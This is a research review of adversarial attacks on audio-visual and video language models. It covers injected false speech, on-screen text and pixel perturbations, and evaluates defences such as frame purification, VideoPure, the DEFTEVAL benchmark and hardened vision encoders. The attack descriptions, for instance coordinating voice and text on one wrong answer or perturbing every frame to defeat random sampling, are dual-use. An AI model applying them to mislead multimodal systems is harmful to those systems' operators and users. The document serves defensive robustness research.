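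Sound that people miss can influence a model, but the large effects in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) came from sound they could hear. Chen and Ghadiyaram added a synthetic voice that states a wrong answer, and asked 16 people whether they noticed it at different volumes. At the lowest volume, people missed the voice in 77% of ratings, and the share of questions on which Qwen2.5-Omni gave the attacker's answer rose only from 18.3% to 21.9%. At the highest volume, everyone noticed the voice, and the share was 54.7%.

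### Why don't the pictures correct the false sound?

Many AVQA questions require both sound and vision, so altered sound may cause errors partly because the intact frames don't contain enough information to answer. Hussain and colleagues don't report how VideoLLaMA2 does on AVQA with a silent soundtrack, which would separate the effect of losing useful sound from the effect of adding misleading sound.

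Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, made this comparison with ordinary sounds. They replaced the soundtracks of short videos with unrelated ones, such as barking for a video of a church bell, and asked separately what was visible and what was audible.

| Model | Seen, original sound | Seen, swapped sound | Heard, original sound | Heard, swapped sound |
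|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 95.3% | 60.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 92.9% | 83.7% | 57.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.7% | 58.7% | 46.6% | 25.2% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 18.5% |

Qwen2.5-Omni identified 71.5% of what was visible when the video was silent and 58.7% when the sound was wrong. False sound therefore misleads the model as well as depriving it of information.

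Relying too heavily on sound may partly explain SoundBreak's results for VideoLLaMA2, which lost over a third of its accuracy on visible content when the sound was wrong, while Qwen3-Omni lost a tenth. But most models are biased towards vision instead. *Tri-PvP* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between picture, sound and text, found that vision dominated in almost every model and condition.

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, traced this bias inside a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni. When the soundtrack didn't match the video, the model's descriptions of the sound scored only 23%, although its internal audio tokens contained enough information to score 61%. When they blocked the answer's attention to the frames in the later layers, the descriptions improved by about half, so vision was suppressing information about the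 sound that the model already had.

In the same experiment, mismatched sound didn't disturb the model's descriptions of the picture. This differs from the 18-point fall that Chen and colleagues measured on a larger version of the model. Their test required the model to choose a label, which may make it more likely to confuse the sound with the picture than writing a free description does.

The content of the audio tokens seems to matter more than how much attention they receive. VideoLLaMA2's average attention score for audio tokens rose to 13.55 under both the audio-feature and hidden-state attacks, but one succeeded on 89% of questions and the other on 15%. The altered sound also doesn't seem to work mainly by drawing attention away from the frames. The combined attack raised the average score for audio tokens from 9.0 to 29.2, but the score for visual tokens fell only from 15.5 to 13.3.

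The effect of attention also depends on the layer. When Hussain and colleagues restricted the audio-attention loss to the first ten of the 28 layers, it succeeded on 39.8% of questions, compared with 2.0% for the last ten. The visual-attention loss worked best in the middle layers, where it succeeded on 27.9%, compared with 18.7% over all layers. False sound may mix with the other tokens in the early layers, so that later attention to the frames comes too late to remove it.

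The third explanation is that the models don't check whether the sound and the picture agree. On a yes-or-no test of whether the sound and picture belonged together, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 49.6%, about the same as guessing. Chen and colleagues then trained it on mismatched pairs. Its accuracy on questions about what was visible in clips with swapped sound rose to 94.4%, but its score on the matching test stayed at 49.6%. The model had learned which stream to use for each question without learning to recognise a conflict between them.

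Other tests fit this explanation. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) muted instruments or replaced whole soundtracks, and found that models described sounds that the picture implied but the audio did not contain. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this error in about 38% of its responses, even with a reasoning mode. Under the combined attack, VideoLLaMA2's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 0.85, compared with 0.93 on the clean inputs. A model that had detected a conflict should have been less confident. These results support the idea of a defence that checks whether sound and picture agree, but none of them shows that the lack of such a check caused the failures in SoundBreak.

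### Are attacks on both sound and picture stronger?

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, altered pixels and waveforms together to fool small audio-visual classifiers. One of their losses pushes the audio features away from the visual features. They developed it after noticing that attacks that transferred better also left the two sets of features less similar. This is only a correlation, since a stronger attack may disturb both sets anyway.

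Combining this loss with one that keeps the disturbance steady over time gave an average success rate of 95.2% across eight classifiers. But every attack in the comparison altered both streams, so the result doesn't show how much altering the second stream added.

Chen and Ghadiyaram compared single and joint attacks directly on language models by adding a voice naming a wrong object, on-screen text naming it, or both. Unlike a perturbation, this requires no gradient or access to the model. The table gives the share of answers that named the attacker's object. The last column gives the share expected if the voice and text worked independently, which is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are their separate success rates.

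| Model and question | Voice | Text | Both | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, seen | 24.3% | 50.3% | 83.1% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, heard | 34.9% | 46.2% | 83.4% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, seen | 2.4% | 5.8% | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, heard | 6.2% | 10.2% | 19.9% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, seen | 0.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, heard | 6.7% | 12.2% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
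| Gemini 3.1 Pro, seen | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, heard | 1.7% | 2.6% | 5.7% | 4.2% |

On Qwen2.5-Omni, combining the two attacks clearly worked better than two independent attempts would have, but on Gemini 3.7 Flash it worked no better. For questions about what is visible, adding the voice didn't help on the two strongest Gemini models.

Despite these low rates, false speech can mislead Gemini. On WorldSense, a multiple-choice benchmark that combines sound and vision, the voice announced one of the wrong options as the answer. With the frames unchanged, Gemini 3.7 Flash chose that option on 43.4% of questions, up from 9.5%, and its accuracy fell from 69.3% to 37.2%. Random noise and unrelated speech had almost no effect on the two models that Chen and Ghadiyaram tested with them. A spoken answer may work more by giving the model a false hint than by disguising what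 it hears.

In another test, the voice and the text named different wrong objects. Qwen2.5-Omni followed the text on 57.6% of questions about visible content and the voice on 20.5%. Its accuracy fell by 56 points, compared with 60 when the voice and text named the same wrong object. Making the two agree therefore helps an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, but adds little for one who only wants the model to be wrong.

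## Does cleaning the frames before the model sees them help?

An operator of a video language model can try to remove a perturbation before it reaches the vision encoder, which researchers call purification or input preprocessing. This changes only the frames, so the operator can add it to any model without retraining. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such methods require little compute but are typically only partly effective against attackers who plan for them.

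There is little evidence on whether cleaning helps video language models, and no published experiment appears to have tested it on them against faint noise. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues cleaned the altered videos in their main experiments, and the section on video defences in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) covers only training and benchmark work. The nearest tests use video classifiers or image language models. The largest study on video language models, DEFTEVAL, uses attacks that don't rely on faint noise.

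### What can each method remove?

JPEG compression stores the fine detail in each small block of a picture coarsely, so, like resizing, it weakens fine-grained perturbations more than smooth ones. A simpler method is to reduce the number of shades. With 16 shades instead of 256, every value from 112 to 127 becomes the same shade. If an attack raises a pixel from 120 to 123, the change disappears, but a rise from 120 to 136 moves the pixel to the next shade and survives. A change from 127 to 128 also crosses into the next shade, so it grows to a full step of 16. Reducing the shades therefore works best when the perturbation limit is well below the size of a step.

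Denoising methods look for a picture that is close to the original but smoother. One of them, total variation minimisation, chooses the picture x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖x′ − x‖² + λ × (total difference between neighbouring pixels of x′)

A larger λ removes more noise, but also more of the texture that distinguishes garlic from onion. The method works only if the perturbation consists of fine detail and the answer doesn't depend on similar detail.

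Random resizing and padding slightly changes the size and position of each frame. This moves a perturbation off the patch grid the attacker computed it for, which helps against perturbations that work only at one exact alignment. An attacker who expects this defense can average the gradient over many random sizes and shifts to find a perturbation that works at most of them.

Diffusion purification first adds noise on purpose:

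noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × random noise

With a = 0.9, the picture and the perturbation both keep 95% of their strength, while the new noise has a strength of 0.32. A perturbation with a strength of 0.1 on the same scale is faint compared with that noise. A diffusion model, trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, then removes both the noise and the perturbation. DiffPure is the best-known version of this method. Adding more noise hides stronger perturbations but also destroys more of the picture, and the diffusion model fills the gaps with content typical of its training data.

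*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that a short run of DiffPure turns an adversarial perturbation into nearly Gaussian noise. This noise can also disturb an image language model, so the paper combines DiffPure with a model trained to tolerate such noise.

Patch removal is meant for visible patches like the one in VidDoS. Local gradient smoothing finds areas with unusually sharp changes between pixels and smooths them. Another method, PAD, finds a region that doesn't fit its surroundings and suppresses it. Neither method has an obvious area to work on when faint noise covers the whole frame.

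The *VidDoS* experiments don't test either method. They do vary how randomly the model picks its words, which is the closest they come to testing a defence, and the answers stayed at 487 to 511 tokens at every setting. The attack also worked with the patch at a random position, so small random shifts of the frame probably wouldn't stop it.

Most of these methods come from research on image classifiers. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) argues that they rely on the picture having a fixed size and the evidence being spread all over it, which isn't true for models reading screenshots and photographs at full resolution. It isn't true for some video questions either. If the question is how many cloves of garlic an on-screen caption lists, the answer may depend on a single digit, which cleaning can make unreadable even when the frame still looks right.

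### How VideoPure cleans a whole clip

*VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted diffusion purification to video. It uses ModelScope, a text-to-video diffusion model, to clean all frames of a clip together. An encoder first shrinks each frame to a grid an eighth as wide and high.

VideoPure then adds the diffusion model's noise prediction for the first frame to every frame, instead of adding random noise. If each frame received its own prediction, the model could reverse the process almost exactly, and would restore the perturbation along with the picture. With separate predictions, a protected video classifier labeled only 37% of attacked clips correctly, compared with 94% when all frames shared the first frame's noise.

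While the diffusion model removes the noise in six steps, VideoPure adjusts the intermediate results to make this sum smaller:

5 × motion loss − 800 × distance from the original input

The motion loss compares neighbouring frames after correcting for movement:

motion loss = sum of |frame i+1, shifted back along its motion − frame i|

The motion loss heavily penalizes flicker that movement can't explain but barely penalizes ordinary movement, such as a moving hand. The distance term pushes the result away from the input, which may be perturbed, and the motion loss is meant to keep this from damaging the clip.

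The process yields seven cleaned versions of the clip. The classifier labels all seven, and the most common label becomes the final label. Voting is harder with a video language model, because the model would have to answer seven times and the operator would need a way to match answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

VideoPure took 8.5 seconds to clean a clip of 32 frames at 224 by 224 pixels on one graphics card, compared with 37.8 seconds for DiffPure with the same diffusion model. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, VideoPure would need almost five minutes to clean the 120 frames of 896 by 512 pixels that Qwen3-VL takes from the one-minute cooking clip.

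### Can a video classifier recover from faint noise?

Jiang and colleagues tested the defences on two classifiers and two sets of about 100 clips, all of which the classifiers labelled correctly when not attacked. The table gives accuracy for one classifier on one set, with a perturbation limit of 4 levels. In every column, the attacker has the classifier's weights. "Unaware" means the attacker doesn't know about the cleaning. TT is an attack designed for video that combines gradients from shuffled versions of the clip.

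| Cleaning | No attack | Gradient descent, unaware | TT, unaware | Gradient descent, aware | Aware, averaging over randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.9% | 11.8% | – | – |
| JPEG | 99% | 8.9% | 13.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Wavelet denoising | 100% | 7.9% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Random frame order | 95% | 84.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 5.9% |
| DiffPure | 94% | 88.2% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 39.6% |
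| VideoPure | 96% | 94.1% | 55.4% | 100% | 97.0% |

JPEG and wavelet denoising barely helped, even against attacks that weren't designed to counter them. Shuffling the frames appeared very effective against ordinary gradient descent, but it failed against an attack designed to account for shuffled clips. Only the two diffusion methods kept more than half of the labels correct under both attacks that didn't account for the defense.

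VideoPure's accuracy was 94.1% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 100% when the attacker did. This is a warning sign, because an attacker who knows about the defence could ignore that knowledge and run the first attack. With a limit of 16 levels, the unaware attacker made 27% of clips fail and the aware attacker made none fail. The aware attack must have followed a misleading gradient.

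An attacker who accounts for the defence needs the gradient through six steps of a diffusion model, which takes a lot of memory. Most defence-aware attacks instead use a shortcut called BPDA. They clean the clip, compute the gradient for the cleaned version and apply it to the original as though the cleaning had changed nothing. This works for a mild filter, but VideoPure is designed to move the clip away from the input.

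Jiang and colleagues also tested parts of VideoPure separately. With only the shared first-frame noise, accuracy was 94.1% against an unaware attacker and 39.6% against an aware one. With the complete method, which adds the voting and the adjustments, it was 94.1% and 100%. These additions therefore made the gradient harder to follow, which was part of their purpose, but didn't help remove a fixed perturbation. A better attack may overcome this apparent protection.

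A defence's lowest accuracy under any attack is a fairer measure than its average, which Jiang and colleagues report as 82.3% for VideoPure. Across the four combinations of classifier and clips, the lowest accuracy was 55% to 66% for VideoPure and 40% to 54% for DiffPure. VideoPure also did better against AutoAttack, a stronger and much slower set of attacks, with 73.3% accuracy to DiffPure's 26.7%, though this test used only 30 clips. An attacker who could choose the best method for each clip would lower all of these figures.

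Jiang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who had no access to the classifier's weights and did not know about the defence. They computed perturbations on one classifier and tested them on the other, with a limit of 16 levels. Accuracy was 32.3% without cleaning, 34.5% with JPEG, 48.7% with DiffPure and 50.8% with VideoPure. VideoPure thus recovered a little over a quarter of the accuracy lost to the attack.

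Attacks that exceed the usual limit on how much each pixel can change are a further problem. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) describes one that alters video with a diffusion model, and tests it against five cleaning methods, including JPEG compression, random resizing and DiffPure. It beat the strongest rival attack by over 17.5% against a learned denoiser, but by only 4.4% against DiffPure.

### What do image language models add?

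A classifier only has to choose among a fixed set of labels, so it may tolerate a loss of detail that would spoil a description. Tests on image language models are closer to the video case because those models also write descriptions, but the tests don't involve frame sampling or motion.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, added random noise to every image before LLaVA processed it. Without this defence, an attack limited to 8 levels lowered the average caption score from 100.3 to 1.1 and accuracy on questions from 54.6% to zero. The noise brought both back to about the level of models trained to resist attacks, with little loss on clean images. The attacker in this test knew the kind and range of the noise, but not the exact noise that would be added, and averaged the attack over many random draws.

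Noise helps here because it disrupts the perturbation more than the picture. The attack has to push the features into an unusual region, and Malik and colleagues found that random noise moves these features much further than it moves clean ones, mostly back towards the original. The cosine similarity between attacked and clean features rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added more noise. But they report that the protection doesn't hold against attackers with full knowledge, and they recommend noise only against attackers who don't know what happens to the image.

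JPEG gives less consistent results. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) tested perturbations meant to give a model's answers a positive, negative or neutral tone. After JPEG compression, the answers had the intended tone in 23%, 10% and 63% of cases, compared with 18%, 16% and 66% for unaltered images. Compression therefore removed nearly all of the effect. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's perturbations survived JPEG in their tests on GPT-5, probably because they contained smoother patterns. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't rely on JPEG alone.

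Attackers can also prepare for these defences. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, a version of the attack that varied the pattern's position during optimisation did better against JPEG, random noise and DiffPure, and even with no defence. Making a perturbation robust to cleaning may therefore make it stronger in general.

To fool a video language model, a perturbation would have to keep working after cleaning on most of the sampled frames. If the cleaning is random and different for each frame, the perturbation may fail on some of them, and the model would then get a few frames that still show garlic. Huang and colleagues' results with partly altered videos suggest that even a few unaltered frames can keep many answers correct. This would give random cleaning an advantage on video that it lacks on single images, but nobody has measured it.

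### What did DEFTEVAL test?

DEFTEVAL (Zhu et al., September 2026) tests whether cleaning the input helps a video language model notice prohibited content that it had missed. It uses 100 videos for each of the 825 combinations of five models, 11 defences, five attacks and three types of content (sexual content, crime and violence).

In three of the attacks, the model mostly doesn't sample the prohibited content. In the other two, every sampled frame contains the content, but the model loses it during processing. None of the five relies on faint adversarial noise. One of the eleven defences is VideoPure. The other ten clean each sampled frame separately. They include DiffPure, random resizing, total variation minimisation and both methods of patch removal described above.

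All these defences were designed to remove a disturbance from a picture that otherwise shows what the model needs. Cleaning can't bring back a frame that the sampler left out. It also has nothing to remove from a frame in which the prohibited content is plainly visible to a person. For these reasons, Zhu and colleagues predicted that the defences would mostly fail.

The test used only videos that the undefended model had failed to flag. The recovery rate is the share of these that the model flags after cleaning, so it is zero without a defence. If a model had missed 600 of 1,000 prohibited videos, a recovery rate of 4% would mean that it now flags 24 of those 600. The rate doesn't show how many of the other 400 the model would stop flagging because cleaning had blurred them. The test also left out harmless videos, so part of the recovery could come from the model becoming more likely to flag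 any video.

### How much did the defences recover?

Cleaning the frames helps very little. Most of the 825 recovery rates are in single digits or zero, and the average is about 4%. The average is 4.9% for content that the model mostly doesn't sample and 3.0% for content that it samples but loses. Some recovery is possible in the first group because some prohibited frames still reach the model.

Recovery rates varied much more between models than between defences. LLaVA-Video-32B and VideoLLaMA3 averaged about 8%, while LLaVA-NeXT-Video averaged 0.1%. Zhu and colleagues attribute 25.4% of the variance in recovery rates to the choice of model, 9.4% to the type of content, 7.9% to the attack and 3.1% to the choice of defence.

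The remaining 54.2% of the variance comes from interactions and chance. An interaction means a defence works for one combination of model, attack and content but not another. Chance is probably a small part, since the random variation expected with 100 videos per combination would explain only about 8% of the total variance.

The 3.1% describes how much the defences differ on average, but because of these interactions, one defence can still do much better than another in a particular case. For sexual content in one of the attacks on LLaVA-Video-32B, recovery ranged from 5% with a method that enlarges and sharpens the picture to 42% with patch removal. In the same test on LLaVA-NeXT-Video, patch removal recovered nothing. The averages don't help much in choosing a defence, so an operator would have to test defences on the model and content in question.

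VideoPure averaged 3.4%, slightly below the 4.2% average of the ten image defences. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the gaps between frames. When 32 frames are sampled from the one-minute cooking clip, neighbouring frames are 1.9 seconds apart. The hand in one frame may have left the picture by the next, so the estimated motion doesn't correspond to anything that happened.

Bad motion estimates are probably not the whole explanation. When Jiang and colleagues removed the motion loss from VideoPure on ordinary clips, accuracy changed by at most four points. But the other parts of the method also depend on continuity between frames. ModelScope was trained on continuous video, and adding the first frame's noise to all 32 frames makes less sense when they show different scenes. Zhu and colleagues didn't run VideoPure on closely spaced frames, which would have tested their explanation directly.

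VideoPure may also have removed some of the prohibited content itself. Zhu and colleagues scored how closely the frames matched a description of that content before and after cleaning, using SigLIP, a model that compares images with text. VideoPure lowered the score by 21.1% where the model samples little of the content and by 29.3% where the content is in every frame, the largest drops of any defence. No defence raised the score by more than 1.3%.

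### Does token compression discard the evidence?

If a model misses prohibited content that appears in every sampled frame, the information must be lost inside the model. Zhu and colleagues suspected that token compression, which shortens the visual input, was the cause. If a model averages four neighbouring patches and only one shows a small object, the object contributes a quarter of the average, and the language model has to recognise it from a mixture that is mostly background.

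They tested this by reducing or removing the compression, with DiffPure and PAD as the defences. In the LLaVA models, they turned off the pooling of 2 × 2 patches, which gives the language model about four times as many visual tokens. ShareGPT4Video tiles all 32 frames into one large picture, so they made that picture larger. Average recovery in these tests rose from 4.8% to 11.0%.

The table compares each model's average recovery in the main study with its gain in this test, averaged over the three types of content.

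| Model | Average recovery, main study | Gain with less compression |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-32B | 8.2% | 12.7 points |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 7.9% | 9.6 points |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 2.4% | 2.2 points |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 2.0% | 2.2 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.1% | 4.5 points |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that extra tokens help only if the model's features contain usable evidence. The first four rows fit this, but LLaVA-NeXT-Video doesn't. It recovered almost nothing in the main study, yet gained twice as much from extra tokens as the two models above it. Compression may have hidden usable evidence in that model's features.

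The gain is good evidence that compression discards useful detail, but it doesn't show that cleaning helps. Zhu and colleagues don't report a result for less compression without a defence, and the extra tokens alone might have produced the same gain. Even with less compression, the models missed 89% of these videos. In the main study's data, all 15 recovery rates for DiffPure on LLaVA-Video-7B are identical to those for PAD, although DiffPure rebuilds the whole frame and PAD suppresses a patch. One set was probably copied by mistake, which would affect the results for that model but hardly change the overall averages.

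DEFTEVAL therefore gives good reason not to rely on input cleaning when the model never samples the evidence or loses it during processing. It doesn't show that cleaning fails against faint noise, because the frames contained none. Less compression might make faint noise more harmful, because a model that keeps more detail may also keep more of the noise.

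## Can the model itself be made harder to fool?

Cleaning the frames leaves the model's weights as they were. Adversarial training changes the weights: during training, the developer attacks the model again and again and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Malik and colleagues write this for a multimodal model as one optimisation inside another. For video it becomes:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(θ; V + δ, question, answer) ]

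Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the loss is high when the model assigns the correct answer a low probability. The inner problem is the attack, which keeps the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss the most, usually with projected gradient descent. The outer problem then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered video. For the cooking clip, the attack searches for noise that makes "garlic" less probable, and the update makes "garlic" more probable despite that noise. The attack has to run again for every batch, because a perturbation computed for the old weights may not work on the new ones.

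### What does adversarial training cost on video?

Ordinary training on one image takes one forward and backward pass. Ten attack steps add ten more passes, so each image costs 11. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of frames, a video of 32 frames costs

32 × (10 + 1) = 352

times as much as ordinary training on one image. The true factor is probably higher for a video language model, since the cost of attention grows faster than the number of tokens.

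Most measurements of this drawback come from small video classifiers. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the repeated attack steps with a single step. Because one step alone tends to give weak protection, the method also shuffles fine detail between frames and trains the classifier to give the same label to mildly and strongly altered versions of a clip. The table gives results for a 3D ResNet-18 on UCF-101, a dataset of 101 human actions. The attack is AutoAttack with a limit of 16 levels.

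| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.1% | 0.8% | not given |
| Adversarial, several steps | 42.5% | 24.5% | 102 minutes |
| Adversarial, one step with the additions | 44.5% | 31.3% | 40 minutes |

The speed-up of nearly 490% in the abstract is relative to a slower competing method. The new method is about 2.5 times as fast as plain adversarial training.

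Some of the paper's other results look wrong. On a second dataset, the classifier with several-step training scored 15.7% on clean videos but 26.4% under projected gradient descent. An attacker can always leave the video unchanged, so a working attack shouldn't raise accuracy by 11 points. The AutoAttack results don't have this problem, but the classifiers are weak even without an attack. Another classifier, pretrained on a larger video collection, reached about 86% on clean UCF-101 clips.

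The attack settings used during training matter too. In *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, Kinfu and Vidal (2022) found that the best step size grows in proportion to the perturbation limit. They also got more robust video classifiers by training with a smaller limit than the one used in testing.

### Hardening only the vision encoder

In 2024, researchers found a way to avoid most of the cost by retraining only the vision encoder, on still images. FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels, questions or language model. It trains a new encoder φ to give altered pictures the features that the original encoder φ₀ gave the clean ones:

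minimise over φ: average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

This is adversarial training with a representation loss. Because the new features stay close to the old ones, a developer can swap the encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) has the same aim but trains a single encoder to produce matching features for the clean and altered pictures. A follow-up, *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), used ten attack steps and limits of 2 and 4 levels.

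Later methods are designed to preserve more of the encoder's ordinary performance. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) guides adversarial training with detailed captions instead of class labels. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that brief adversarial training of an already trained encoder greatly reduces its performance on clean images, and instead uses adversarial training from the start, as the encoder learns from images and captions.

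### What did the June 2026 study find?

Malik and colleagues compared hardened encoders inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image model that Mei and colleagues attacked. Training LLaVA with every candidate would be expensive, so they first ran a cheaper test. It learns a single matrix W that translates a hardened encoder's features into those of ordinary CLIP, by minimising

average of 1 − cos(CLIP features, W × hardened features)

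CLIP can label a picture by finding the text whose features are closest to the picture's, and after the translation, the hardened encoder can do the same. Malik and colleagues attacked the hardened encoder with ten steps and a limit of one level, and measured how often it still chose the right label. An encoder that does well on this test should stay robust when it is used with a language model.

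Two large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did best. Their developers had trained them under attack on a huge collection of captioned web images, and then on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. Encoders hardened on ImageNet alone did much worse. The table shows how the encoders performed inside LLaVA under the study's strongest attack, which had full access to the model and a limit of 8 levels.

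| Vision encoder | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Accuracy on questions, clean | Accuracy on questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, hardened on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, web training only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
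| AdvXLCLIP-L, then adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The test predicted the order correctly, but this was a weak check because the main comparison includes only one of the encoders that did badly in the test, ViT-B/16. It is also far smaller than AdvXL-G, which has a billion parameters according to *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), a forerunner of the study. Malik and colleagues conclude that the critical factor is large-scale adversarial training on images with text, rather than scale alone. The results for ViT-B/16 can't separate these explanations, because it had less training data and fewer parameters as well as no text. The comparison of AdvXLCLIP-L with FARE is more convincing, since both encoders are the same size as ordinary CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L did better on clean images and roughly three times as well at captioning attacked ones.

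The last row adds adversarial training of LLaVA itself, with three attack steps per example. This worked only with an encoder that was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, the same training cut the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and gave the model no robustness to attack. Updating the encoder along with the language model, instead of keeping it fixed, also lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Apparently, the language model can learn to handle slightly disturbed features but can't learn much from features that an attack has destroyed.

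Even the best model answers 70% of the questions wrongly under attack. Hardening also makes models less accurate on clean pictures, especially on fine detail. On questions about text in images, accuracy fell from 42.9% with ordinary CLIP to 31.0% with FARE and 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L. A model with FARE might therefore misread a caption such as "Add 3 cloves of garlic" in an unaltered video. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also found that hardened CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests with natural variation in the pictures.

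### Has anyone tried a hardened encoder on video?

No published experiment appears to have put a hardened encoder into a video language model and then attacked it. Zhu and colleagues describe FARE and Sim-CLIP as defences for such models, but they test only methods that clean the input.

An early version of the Trust-videoLLMs benchmark, *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025), shows that ordinary video models differ a great deal in how well they withstand attacks. After an attack on a few key frames, VideoLLaMA3-7B's accuracy stayed at 66%, while LLaVA-Video-7B's fell from 66% to 49%. The paper mentions adversarial training as a possible reason why some open models did well. Comparing finished models can't test that idea, because they also differ in their encoders, training data and compression methods. A useful experiment would change only the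 encoder in a single video model.

Robustness gained by training on images may not carry over to video, for several reasons. The image study considered perturbations of up to 8 levels, while many video attacks use 16. Qwen3-VL combines frames in pairs and passes on features from three intermediate depths of its encoder, but FARE's loss controls only the features at the encoder's output. Encoders such as LanguageBind mix information across frames, and training on still images never exposes the layers that do this to a perturbation coordinated over time.

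Pooling should preserve some of the benefit of hardening. If hardening cuts the shift in each frame's features to a quarter, the shift in their average also falls to a quarter, provided all the frames move in the same direction. But the language model may react differently to 32 slightly disturbed frames than to one. The extra frames could give it more chances to recognise the garlic, but they could also mislead it by consistently hinting at sugar.

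Frame sampling adds another target. A question-guided sampler often scores frames with its own image-text model. Hardening the main encoder does not make that model or the audio encoder any harder to fool.

### Changing how the model samples and combines its input

A developer can also change the steps around the encoder. Zhu and colleagues propose improving sampling coverage, preserving more visual tokens, and balancing vision and language better. They also suggest a check that re-examines a video if the model has probably discarded something important. Apart from their test of token compression, they report no experiments on these proposals.

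**Unpredictable sampling** should hinder an attacker who alters only the frames the model is expected to take, as Zhang and colleagues did with Qwen3-VL. Suppose the attacker alters 32 of the 1,800 frames in the cooking clip, one in each of 32 equal stretches, and the model picks a random frame from each stretch. On average it gets

32 × 32 / 1,800 = 0.57

altered frames. This costs almost no computation, though the same question may get different answers on different runs, which makes errors harder to reproduce. The clean frames may be enough to save many answers, as in Huang and colleagues' tests. However, an attacker who knows about the random choice can alter every frame. I2V-MLLM, CAVALRY-V and X-Transfer already do, so unpredictable sampling would give little protection against them.

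Sampling more frames makes the model less likely to miss a short event or see only altered frames. Going from two frames a second to four would double the visual tokens Qwen3-VL takes from the cooking clip, from 26,880 to 53,760. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of noise attacks, extra frames clearly weakened only the output-loss attack.

**Keeping more visual tokens** should help when compression hides a small object or a faint detail. Reducing compression more than doubled the recovery rate in Zhu and colleagues' tests, though these involved no faint noise. Turning off Qwen3-VL's merging of 2 × 2 blocks would raise the cooking clip's total to 107,520 tokens. An attacker with the weights could still compute a new perturbation for the uncompressed model, and there would be less averaging to weaken it. Extra tokens also would not remove a visible patch like the one in *VidDoS*.

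**A better balance between vision and language** is the hardest of these changes to judge. If a model guesses from the question instead of using the video, giving vision more influence should improve its answers on clean video. It should also help when weak but genuine visual evidence gets lost among the text. But it could also make perturbations more harmful. FMM-Attack already made Video-ChatGPT perform worse than a black video did, and a model that relied more on its visual features might be misled further by false ones.

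The language model needs to rely on visual features when they are sound and discount them when they aren't. The closest evidence that training can teach this comes from the last step of the June 2026 study, which kept the robust encoder fixed and adversarially trained the parts after it. This raised accuracy under attack by 4.3 points but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 2.5 points. An attacker who knows how the model now weighs visual features can include the language model in the attack, though this takes more computation.

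**Checking whether sound and picture agree** should hinder attacks that alter only one of them, such as the perturbations in *SoundBreak*. The check would have to be a separate component or a new skill, since Qwen2.5-Omni failed Chen and colleagues' matching test. It would add computation and raise false alarms on dubbed films, voice-overs and background music. It would also miss many wrong answers, since a sizzling pan sounds much the same whether the model identifies garlic or sugar in it.

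An attacker who knows about the check can alter both streams so that they support the same false story. Chen and Ghadiyaram did something similar by adding a voice and on-screen text that named the same wrong object, though they weren't trying to get past a check. No one has published a test of such a check in a language model against altered sound or video.

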